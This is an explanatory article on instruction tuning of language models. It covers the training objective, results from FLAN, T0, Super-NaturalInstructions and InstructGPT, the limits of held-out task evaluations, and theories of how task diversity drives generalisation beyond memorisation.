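# Instruction tuning as a training objective: what fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and outcomes teaches language models

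## What instruction tuning is and what it is meant to teach

Instruction tuning is a stage of language model development in which a model that already predicts text well is trained further on pairs of instructions and outcomes that fulfil them. A pair might be a request for a recipe and the recipe, or an instruction to translate a sentence and the translation. Developers hope the model will then carry out instructions that appear in none of the pairs. Google's FLAN and OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method well known in 2021 and 2022, and it has been part of building chat assistants ever since.

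Instruction tuning starts with a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Nothing in this procedure marks a piece of text as a request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may continue it with "Give me a recipe for cake", a reasonable guess if the line comes from a list of requests. An instruction-tuned model instead starts to explain how to make tiramisu.

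The gap between a base model and its tuned copy is large even when the tuning is slight. Hewitt and colleagues tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,030 pairs. They then compared the two models using AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model picks the better of two answers to the same request. The untuned model won 2.4% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

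### The objective

Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training that raises the probability of given reference outputs. Take *k* pairs and write *x*<sub>i</sub> for the *i*-th instruction and *y*<sub>i</sub> for its reference response. The objective, as Hewitt and colleagues define it, is to make the following average as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

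where θ stands for the parameters of the network and *p* for the probability that the network gives to the whole reference response once it has the instruction. The negative logarithm is the loss. It is zero when the model is certain of the reference response and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

A model produces a response one token at a time, so its probability is a product of token probabilities and its loss is a sum. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, a study of fine-tuning a small model for statistics, give this token-by-token form. For a single pair with instruction *x* and response *y*, whose *t*-th token is *y*<sub>t</sub>,

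$$-\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. The three losses are about 0.69, 0.92 and 3.00, and they add up to 4.61. The third token contributes most of the loss and so does the most to change the model. The term *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for the earlier tokens of the reference response, even where the model would have written something else, so in this kind of training the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

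Practitioners usually quote the loss per token, which converts back into a probability. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) calculates that a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. The book also explains that the sum typically runs over response tokens only because the user supplies the prompt when the model is in use, so training the model to predict it has little point.

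Zeng and Huang point out that instruction tuning has the same objective as any other supervised fine-tuning and differs only in its data. The objective contains no term for instructions outside the training set, so a network that memorised all *k* responses and produced nonsense for every other request would minimise it just as well as one that had learned to follow instructions. If tuned models do handle unseen instructions, the cause must be the choice of pairs, the way networks fit data, or what the model learned in pre-training.

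### A single pair in its training format

Before training, software turns each pair into one string with markers that separate the parts. In the format that Hewitt and colleagues use, the string for the tiramisu pair contains, in order, a start-of-sequence token, a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the recipe, and an end-of-sequence token.

The network processes the whole string in one pass and makes a prediction at every position. The training program ignores the predictions inside the user's turn and compares each prediction from the assistant marker onward with the reference. The correct token after the marker is "Tiramisu", the correct token after "Tiramisu" is "is", and so on through the recipe. The correct token after the last word is the end marker, which is how the model learns to stop. When someone later uses the model, the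 software fills in everything through the assistant marker, and the model continues from there.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the words "user" and "assistant" contributed to their results, since a base model has seen plenty of dialogue. They replaced the words with the letters A and B, and their conclusions stayed the same.

### Pair training beside preference training and reinforcement learning

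Developers rarely train on instruction-response pairs alone. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages of training, distinguishes three methods by what they teach: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches judgment. Preference tuning uses a learned model of which responses people prefer. In RLVR, the model being trained writes its own responses, and a program such as a unit test determines which of them earn a reward.

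Fine-tuning on pairs usually comes before reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, describes training the Super model with two stages of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with both verifiable and preference-based rewards, then a stage in which the model learns from several specialised versions of itself. The pairs are also very different from the earlier tiramisu example. Other language models wrote the solutions to NVIDIA's mathematics, science and coding problems, and NVIDIA discarded any reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens.

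Other developers have changed the order. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest, the team first trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, one of them for both instruction following and abstention, and merged their weights into a single model. The team did supervised fine-tuning last, on 330 billion tokens, to fix the merged model's remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents. This step took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training. For the smallest model, the team skipped it and distilled from several teacher models instead.

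Instruction data now also enters training much earlier. The pre-training corpus of *K2-Horizon* includes instruction-following data and data in the style of supervised fine-tuning. The team added more in mid-training, a continuation of next-token prediction on selected text, along with records of agents at work in the model's chat format. A recent "base model" may therefore have been trained on many instruction-outcome pairs before instruction tuning begins, which complicates any experiment on what the tuning adds. Because of this problem, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their 2024 tests on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, a weaker model whose developers had not deliberately put such data into pre-training, and reached similar conclusions.

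### Learning a task from its description

*What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the hope behind instruction tuning. The setup has an instruction language *R*, which may be English or a formal notation, and a set of tasks *T* = {*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>m</sub>}. Each task *t*<sub>j</sub> has a description *r*<sub>j</sub> in *R* and a set *D*<sub>j</sub> of examples, each an input with its correct output. Training uses the descriptions and examples of only some tasks, *T*<sup>train</sup>, and testing uses the rest, *T*<sup>test</sup> = *T* \ *T*<sup>train</sup>. For a test task, the model receives the description and an input without ever having seen a solved example of that task.

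Ordinary machine learning is a special case of this scheme. In single-task learning, the set *T* has one member, the same task is used for training and test, and the description is empty. Adding a description would not help, because it would be identical in every example and so could not distinguish them. In multi-task learning, there are several tasks, perhaps each with a short prefix that names it, but every test task has already occurred in training. An arbitrary prefix such as "task 17" is enough there, but it would be useless in instruction learning, because a new code carries no information about what to do. By contrast, prompting a base model uses descriptions but no training examples, so the model must already have learned *R* in pre-training.

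Finlayson and colleagues chose regular expressions as their instruction language. A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings, and the task is to decide whether a given string belongs to the set. The expression `a*b` stands for any number of a's followed by one b, and `(ab)*` for any number of repetitions of ab. Suppose a model is trained on examples showing that aab fits `a*b` while aaa does not, and that abab fits `(ab)*` while aab does not. It might then be tested on `(a*b)*`, which arranges the same symbols in a way that no training example does. The string aabab fits this expression, as aab followed by ab, and aba does not. According to Finlayson and colleagues, this kind of learning is feasible because the instruction language is compositional, so a model can learn its parts in training and combine them differently at the test.

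### New inputs, new wordings and new tasks

"Generalisation" can mean at least three things here, and a result about one of them may say little about the others.

A model transfers to new inputs when it applies a known instruction to material it has not seen. For example, a model trained on examples of the regular expression `a*b` may judge whether the new string `aaaab` matches, or one trained to summarise articles may summarise an article published today. Any useful machine-learning system does this, even one that cannot read instructions.

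In transfer to new wordings, the task stays the same but its description changes. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of the regular expressions `a*` and `aa*|(aa)*`, which look different but describe the same strings. In English, "Summarise this article" might become "Give me the gist of this piece". A model can succeed by recognising that the new instruction is close to an old one and doing what it did before.

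The formal statement requires transfer to new tasks, where the description calls for an operation that no training pair performed. Examples are `(a*b)*` and, for a model trained only on summaries and translations, "List everyone the article quotes". The model has to work out the operation from the description itself.

The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Finlayson and colleagues discuss SCAN, a test in which a model converts commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. One can treat SCAN as a single task with each command as an input, or treat each command as a separate task with no input. The same score measures transfer to new inputs under the first description and to new tasks under the second. In English, how new a task is can also be a matter of degree. Judging the tone of product reviews is a new task for a model trained on film reviews, but not a very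 new one. An instruction also counts as unseen if it is missing from the fine-tuning pairs, even though the pre-training text may have contained it and its answer thousands of times.

### Three readings of what the pairs teach

The most ambitious interpretation is that the pairs teach a general ability to read and carry out instructions. In Finlayson's terms, the model learns the language *R*, and the training tasks are only the material it learns from. Zeng and Huang describe instruction tuning this way, as training models to interpret instructions and generalise to new tasks. If they are right, tuned models should be able to follow newly invented rules that no web page explains, and should do so better as the training instructions become more varied.

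Another view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that the model's abilities come mostly from pre-training. On this view, the base model can already write the recipe, and training on the pairs selects a style of response that brings this ability out. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the model might need to learn only that it should follow the instruction rather than continue it as a pattern, and that texts like the reference responses are desirable. They also found that training on responses without instructions produces much of the effect. If the hypothesis is right, a small and even rather poor set of pairs should help a lot, but no set should give the model an ability that it didn't gain in pre-training.

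Zeng and Huang's experience shows that training on pairs does not always bring out an ability easily. They started with the base version of LLaMA-3.2-3B, another Meta model, and applied instruction tuning, further supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but did not obtain meaningful statistical reasoning. Specialisation worked when they started with the version Meta had already instruction-tuned. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pairs, because Meta's version had received far more training after pretraining. The base model may have lacked the ability, or it may have had the ability but their pairs failed to bring it out.

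The least flattering reading is that the pairs mostly teach the training tasks and similar ones. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, that the improvements can be superficial. They cite work in which tuned models copied the structure of the training data regardless of factual correctness and failed on tasks outside it. Users may not notice, because a polished answer invites trust even when its reasoning is unsound. If this reading is right, scores should fall as test instructions become less similar to the training set, even if the answers stay fluent.

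All three readings can be partly true of the same model, for different instructions, and common tests don't distinguish them well. All three predict high scores on new inputs. Good performance on a new task described in plain English counts against the view that the model learned only the training tasks, but it leaves open whether the model worked out the task from the description or already knew it from pre-training. Distinguishing those two possibilities requires either a task that the model cannot have learned in pre-training or a model that had no pre-training.

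## Experiments with large collections of ordinary language tasks

The claim that instruction tuning teaches a general skill comes from experiments published in 2021 and 2022. Researchers tuned pre-trained models on dozens or hundreds of ordinary language tasks with written instructions, then tested them on tasks left out of the training set. The models are obsolete, and their scores are useful only for comparison with one another. But developers were not yet mixing instruction data into pre-training on today's scale, so the difference between a tuned model and its base model is easier to interpret than it would be now.

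### The collections and their main results

Researchers often build language datasets by giving paid crowdworkers detailed guidelines for writing examples. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the guidelines for nine datasets and divided them into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage. They called the collection Natural Instructions and tuned BART, a 140-million-parameter model, on 49 of the tasks. On the other 12, BART scored 32 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference. A copy that never received the instructions scored 13. Copies trained directly on the test tasks averaged 66, so the instructions closed about a third of the gap.

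Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) extended the collection to 1,616 tasks of 76 types in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They set aside all tasks of 12 types for testing and dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. This left 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks in English. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on the test tasks. Its base model, a version of Google's T5, scored 30.2, and a T5 trained on the test tasks scored 74.3. Each test prompt contained two worked examples as well as a definition of the task, so the model did not have to rely on the definition alone.

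In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) made FLAN by fine-tuning LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test one cluster, they trained a separate model on the others. When they tested natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed paraphrase detection from training because the two tasks are so similar. Using the template that scored best on validation data, FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples.

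Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with an 11-billion-parameter T5 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They also used 62 datasets, which they grouped into 12 tasks. They withheld four of these tasks at once when training their model, T0: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from those tasks.

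Google then combined the earlier public collections into a set of 1,836 tasks and used it to tune PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, reports an average improvement of 9.4% for the resulting Flan-PaLM. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses a different average, which covers two held-out benchmarks and two groups of tasks that were also in the training data. On that measure, the largest PaLM rose from 66.2 to 70.3 and the smallest from 27.1 to 47.5.

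*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its customers' requests instead of academic datasets. About 40 contractors supplied answers for a training set of some 13,000 prompts. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on these pairs and then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings of outputs. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training, but OpenAI did not withhold any type of task, so these percentages do not measure transfer to new tasks.

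### Training without the instructions

A tuned model might improve just from training on many tasks, whether or not it uses the instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained two more versions of FLAN. One received only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. The other also received the name of the task and dataset before each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The scores below are for task clusters that the models were not trained on.

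| Prompt in training | Prompt at test | Inference | Reading comprehension | Questions without a source text | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

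Wei and colleagues concluded that training with instructions is crucial. Part of the drop in performance without them could come from a mismatch, since a model trained without instructions is first given them at test time. The last row shows the result without this mismatch, and the average is only slightly higher. Even that small rise depends on one inference dataset with only 56 examples.

Training with dataset names instead of full instructions still worked surprisingly well for translation. The resulting model averaged 25.9 on the same six translation tests, compared with 30.7 for FLAN and only about 10 for the untuned model, which was tested with different prompts. The model may have learned to act on words in the names, such as "translation" and "French".

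Wei and colleagues' results for the untuned model also help to show where the abilities came from. On French-to-English translation, it scored 7.2 with no worked examples and 34.7 with five, while FLAN scored 35.5 with none. The base model could evidently translate already, and tuning helped about as much as five examples in the prompt. But on the first part of ANLI, a hard inference test where guessing scores 33.3, the untuned model scored 39.6 without examples and 39.0 with five, while FLAN scored 47.7. Here tuning added something that examples in the prompt did not bring out.

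Mishra and colleagues found that how much instructions help depends on the task. On classification tasks, BART scored 0 without instructions, 7 with a one-sentence prompt, and 50 with the prompt and a full definition. On verification tasks, it scored 7 both without instructions and with all of them.

Instructions were sometimes a hindrance. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks that consist of completing a sentence or paragraph. Sanh and colleagues had a similar problem with HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best ending for a passage. When they removed the instruction from the prompt, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that T0 had learned to carry out whatever it reads, because the instruction described the same task that T0 did better without it.

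T0 also did poorly with instructions in another style. On the test tasks of Wang and colleagues it scored 32.3, barely more than the 30.2 of the untuned T5. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because T0 had trained on much shorter prompts in a different style. In their own experiments with a 3-billion-parameter T5, a model trained on task definitions scored 45.0 when tested with definitions. A model trained on pairs of worked examples scored 22.4 on the same test because it had not learned to follow definitions.

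### More tasks, more examples and larger models

If tuning teaches a general skill, a wider range of instructions should help with unseen ones. Wei and colleagues withheld three task clusters and added the other seven to the training set one at a time. The average score on the withheld clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off after seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one also improved performance by almost 10%. Using ten phrasings of each instruction instead of one made hardly any difference. But Sanh and colleagues found that going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets. They suggest that their prompts, which volunteers wrote in many styles, were more varied than those of Wei and colleagues.

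Wang and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. The score on unseen tasks rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, up to all 757, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Adding examples of each task stopped helping at 64, although the collection holds about 3,100 per task on average. More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large, tuned on 757 tasks, scored 48.0, close to the 48.4 of the 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on 128.

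*The Flan Collection* (2023) extends the curve to 1,836 tasks, again with T5 models. Scores on unseen tasks kept rising log-linearly, while scores on tasks from the training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly. That pattern is difficult to explain if the pairs teach only the training tasks.

The evidence on whether small models benefit from instruction tuning is contradictory, and capacity alone does not seem to decide it. Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved the two largest models' performance on unseen tasks and harmed that of the other three. They proposed that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity. But tuning helped Mishra and colleagues' BART, which is smaller than any of these, and Sanh and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter T0. Sanh and colleagues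 point to their more varied prompts and to the different pre-training of T5, the model underlying T0, which learned to fill in missing pieces of text. Pre-training cannot be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, a next-token predictor like FLAN, gained 20 points from the larger collection. That gain is on an average that includes some training tasks, however.

### Requests in French and questions about code

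More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. Ouyang and colleagues still found that the model often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, in French. They also asked about the purpose of a list in a short Python function. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the purpose in prose, though not quite correctly.

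Ouyang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. The evidence is slight. They chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure it, and they note that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. GPT-3 could also do these tasks if prompted carefully enough, and it answered the Python question about half the time, so the tuning did not teach the model French or Python. The habit of treating a request as something to fulfil seems to have carried over from the English data. But the examples come from the model after reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of this habit the pairs alone had taught.

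How well instruction following carried over to new requests depended on the training data. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0, then compared both with a GPT-3 tuned only on the 13,000 prompts in their own supervised set. On customers' requests, the contractors preferred the FLAN version to the model tuned on OpenAI's data 29.8% of the time, and the T0 version 26.8% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues explain that classification and question answering, which are common in academic collections, made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. OpenAI's data also had an advantage because it came from the same source as the test prompts.

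### The limits of held-out tasks

Whether a task counts as new depends on how researchers divide tasks into categories. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters are partly subjective, and Sanh and colleagues call the categories fuzzy. The choice can change the result, as it did in two of Mishra and colleagues' tests. With a random split, in which the training set contained 11 of the 13 question-writing tasks, BART scored 32 and a version of GPT-3 that they did not tune scored 24. When they withheld all the question-writing tasks, BART scored 17 and GPT-3 scored 33. Since GPT-3 scored higher in the second test, its tasks were evidently not harder, so BART's higher score with the random split probably depended on having trained on similar tasks.

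The same problem affects the curves that plot score against the number of training tasks. A larger random sample of tasks gives the model more practice in reading instructions, but it is also more likely to include a task closely related to the test task. Either could make the score rise steadily. Wang and colleagues excluded whole categories of tasks from training, which makes near-duplicates of the test tasks less likely but does not rule out less closely related ones.

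Exposure to the test tasks during pre-training is even harder to rule out. Wei and colleagues searched LaMDA-PT's pre-training text for sequences of roughly 13 words that also occur in the test examples. They found many, but the model did not generally do worse on the examples without such overlap. Such a search can only find copies of test questions, so it misses other examples of the same kind of task. Sanh and colleagues note that many websites consist of trivia questions and answers, which is ordinary training data for question answering, and they suspect that such material explains much of what base models can do without examples. They decline to say why instructions help with new tasks.

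Real collections also differ in several ways at once. OpenAI's data differed from the FLAN collection in its writers and subjects, and its answers were longer and more open-ended, so its success does not show which difference mattered. Adding a cluster to FLAN adds instructions, subjects and answer formats together. Wang and colleagues found that examples stop helping at 64 per task, which makes quantity alone an unlikely cause, but their tasks still vary in quality and difficulty as well as in meaning.

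### The cost of instruction data

Mishra and colleagues spent between 5 and 34 hours preparing each task, even though the guidelines and examples already existed. Wang and colleagues relied on 88 contributors, whose submissions typically went through four to six rounds of review over several days. By contrast, supervised tuning of the largest GPT-3 took little computing power: 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues say it would be prohibitively expensive for people to supervise a model on every task it performs.

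Language models can write instructions much more cheaply than people can. *Self-Instruct* (2022) had a model generate new instructions with inputs and answers, then checked a random sample of 200. Most of the instructions made sense, but the inputs and answers contained more errors. Many of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, which may be good enough for training. They are less suitable for experiments, because errors in the reference answers add another difference between datasets. This is a reason to study tasks that a program generates, such as string rewriting, where the program can compute the correct answer and researchers can vary the number of instructions while keeping everything else fixed.

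### Instructions at the scale of pre-training

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, reduced the cost by taking requests from real users and answers from existing documents. They gathered about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and other sources. After filtering these, they used a small language model to turn about 18 million into templates by replacing specific details with blanks, as in "Compare ___ with ___". A search program matched each web document with templates that the document could fill. A second model filled in the blanks and wrote an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. A third model graded the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded everything below 4. From one large web corpus, this process produced about 1.08 billion instructions using 4.3 million different templates.

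Patel and colleagues then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch only on such pairs and compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. With 300 billion tokens, the model trained on pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a selection of questions from academic benchmarks, and the model trained on documents scored 24.0%. With 23 billion tokens, the scores were 31.7% and 17.8%. A judge model also compared the answers of the two 300-billion-token models and preferred those of the model trained on pairs 63.6% of the time.

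Training on pairs gave the model an advantage because the tests consist of questions and requests. This does not fully explain its results, because it also beat several models trained on documents that other researchers had rephrased or converted into questions and answers. The best of those models scored 27.1% on MixEval. The model trained on ordinary documents received no instruction tuning before the test, so the experiment does not show that a billion pairs work better than the usual sequence of pre-training followed by a much smaller set of pairs.

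The experiment also does not separate the skill of following instructions from the knowledge needed to answer, since the model learned both from the same pairs. Patel and colleagues estimate that the number of different templates in use grows with the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so ten times as many documents yield only about 1.7 times as many templates. Around half of the instructions come from a single question-answering dataset. The researchers removed queries that overlapped with common benchmarks, but they did not withhold any type of task. With 18 million templates based on real requests, an everyday task that still counted as unseen would be hard to find.

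## What fitting the training pairs requires of a model

Models that fit the training pairs equally well can still respond differently to unseen instructions, because the training objective covers only those pairs. The number and variety of instructions in the pairs affect which of these models training is likely to produce.

### From one instruction to many

Suppose every pair contains the instruction "Translate into French" and a different English sentence. Because the instruction never changes, a model that ignores it can reach the lowest possible loss. Such a model may still produce French when someone asks for German.

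Adding pairs that begin "Translate into German" would force the model to use the instruction, but only to tell two cases apart. With twenty instructions, it could store twenty behaviours in a lookup table and use the instruction to select one. These behaviours would work on new inputs, but an unseen instruction would at best select the behaviour stored for the most similar instruction. With thousands of instructions the table becomes large, and working out the behaviour from the instruction's words may take less capacity than storing every entry.

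In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found something close to such a table in models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Each instruction in the training demonstrations appears with nearly the same movement every time, so a model that chooses a movement by its instruction fits the data as well as one that works out what the scene requires. The researchers altered the instruction or the scene, usually so that the old movement would fail, and classified 381 attempts by one model. The model repeated or recombined familiar movements in 69% of them and at least roughly met the new requirement in 27%.

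More demonstrations of the same kind did not close the gap. The researchers had more success with demonstrations in which one instruction requires different movements in different scenes, and a loss that trains on matching demonstrations together. On a real arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. The original models had not used the scene to choose a movement because they could fit the training data without it, just as a model can fit the French-only pairs without reading the instruction.

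Small text models can also fit their training data perfectly and still fail on new combinations. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on artificial sequences. They made up 100 "facts", each a pair of arbitrary tokens, and inserted each fact into sequences from one to nine of ten templates. The networks eventually recalled every fact in the templates where they had seen it, regardless of how many templates were used. But networks trained with few templates per fact sometimes never learned to recall the facts in the remaining templates, depending on how the templates differed.

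A lack of capacity does not explain this. Behnia and colleagues reused a high-diversity network's layers for converting tokens to and from vectors, and trained the remaining layers on the low-diversity data. The resulting network could generalise. So parameters that handle the new combinations exist in each case, but ordinary training on low-diversity data does not always find them.

### The storage cost of memorised rules

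A small calculation shows why a large number of instructions might favour a general procedure. Take rules that replace three letters with three others, such as "abc becomes xyz". There are 26<sup>6</sup> of them, or about 309 million, so specifying one takes

$$6 \times \log_2 26 \approx 28.2 \text{ bits}$$

A model that memorises its rules needs about 2,820 bits for 100 rules and 2.8 million bits for 100,000. A general procedure copies the six letters from the instruction, finds the first three in the input and replaces them with the other three. Its length is the same for any number of rules. A 1,000-bit procedure would be shorter than the memorised rules once there were 36 of them, and a 100,000-bit procedure would be shorter once there were about 3,500.

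This calculation is only an illustration, because both figures for the general procedure are invented and a network is unlikely to store rules in the shortest possible code. It also understates how much information memorising requires, because a model with stored rules still needs a way to find and replace letters in new inputs. A pre-trained model may need very little extra information for the general procedure if, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest, it already contains a mapping from instructions to responses.

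A further assumption is that training tends to find the solution that needs less storage, although the objective does not reward saving storage. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) found evidence of a switch to such a solution in string rewriting, where models handled unseen rules only once the training rules were diverse enough. The most detailed explanation of this kind of switch comes from research on a related skill, in-context learning.

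### A diversity threshold in linear regression

In-context learning means picking up a task from worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes the model as learning hidden "concepts" in pre-training and then inferring from the prompt which one applies. Its theory assumes that the pre-training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple text generators in which an unobserved state determines the probabilities of the next token. A model that only recognised concepts it had already learned would do badly on a task unlike any of them.

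In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers can solve tasks that were not in their training data. They give the set of all instructions for an AI assistant as an example of the tasks one would like a model to learn, but they studied linear regression because they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden vector *w* of eight numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with an input vector *x* and the target *w* · *x* plus some noise, and the model predicts each target from the examples before it. They trained transformers from scratch on a fixed set of *M* task vectors, then tested the models on new task vectors.

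They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The first knows the *M* training vectors and averages them, giving more weight to those that explain the examples well:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here *E*<sub>i</sub> is the sum of squared errors that vector *i* makes on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in these experiments. A vector whose *E*<sub>i</sub> is 2 higher than another's gets less than a fiftieth of the other's weight. The other predictor, ridge regression, calculates a vector directly from the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero. It is the best choice when a task can be any vector from the full distribution.

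With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of adding more sequences per task changed at a threshold between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below it, more sequences made the transformers more like the memorising predictor. Above it, more sequences made them more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss, so minimising the objective cannot fully explain their behaviour.

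The threshold depended on the task and the network. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup> tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, also lowered the threshold but made the network somewhat less accurate. These figures are therefore not an estimate of how many instructions an assistant needs to be trained on.

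### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between how well a predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. Their account is Bayesian: it starts with a prior preference among predictors and updates that preference as data accumulate. The memorising predictor *M* assumes that every task is one of those in the training set. The generalising predictor *G* assumes that tasks come from the wider distribution behind that set. After *N* steps of training on *D* tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

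$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr)$$

*L* is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks and *K* is its complexity, in principle the length of the shortest program that implements it. No one can compute that length exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and used the smallest compressed size. The constants α, β and γ depend on the setting and the network. Under this account, a transformer's output should be a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−η</sup>) on the memorising predictor.

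Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the simpler, generalising predictor. Memorising fits the training tasks better, so the first term grows with *N* and can eventually outweigh the complexity term. A network may therefore generalise for a while and then lose the ability. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor longer, as in the three-letter calculation, and delays the switch to memorising more than proportionally.

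Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on linear regression, classification, and estimating the proportions of different balls in an urn. They fitted the three constants to some combinations of training time and task diversity and predicted the transformers' outputs for others. Across 72 sets of these combinations, which varied in network width, prompt length and task dimension, the predictions had an average R² of 0.97 for regression, an average agreement of 0.92 for classification, and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. These results are impressive for three constants, but they cover only prompts from the training tasks, and the researchers leave new tasks to future work. They also chose settings in which two predictors explain most of the behaviour, whereas a language model might follow an instruction in many partly correct ways.

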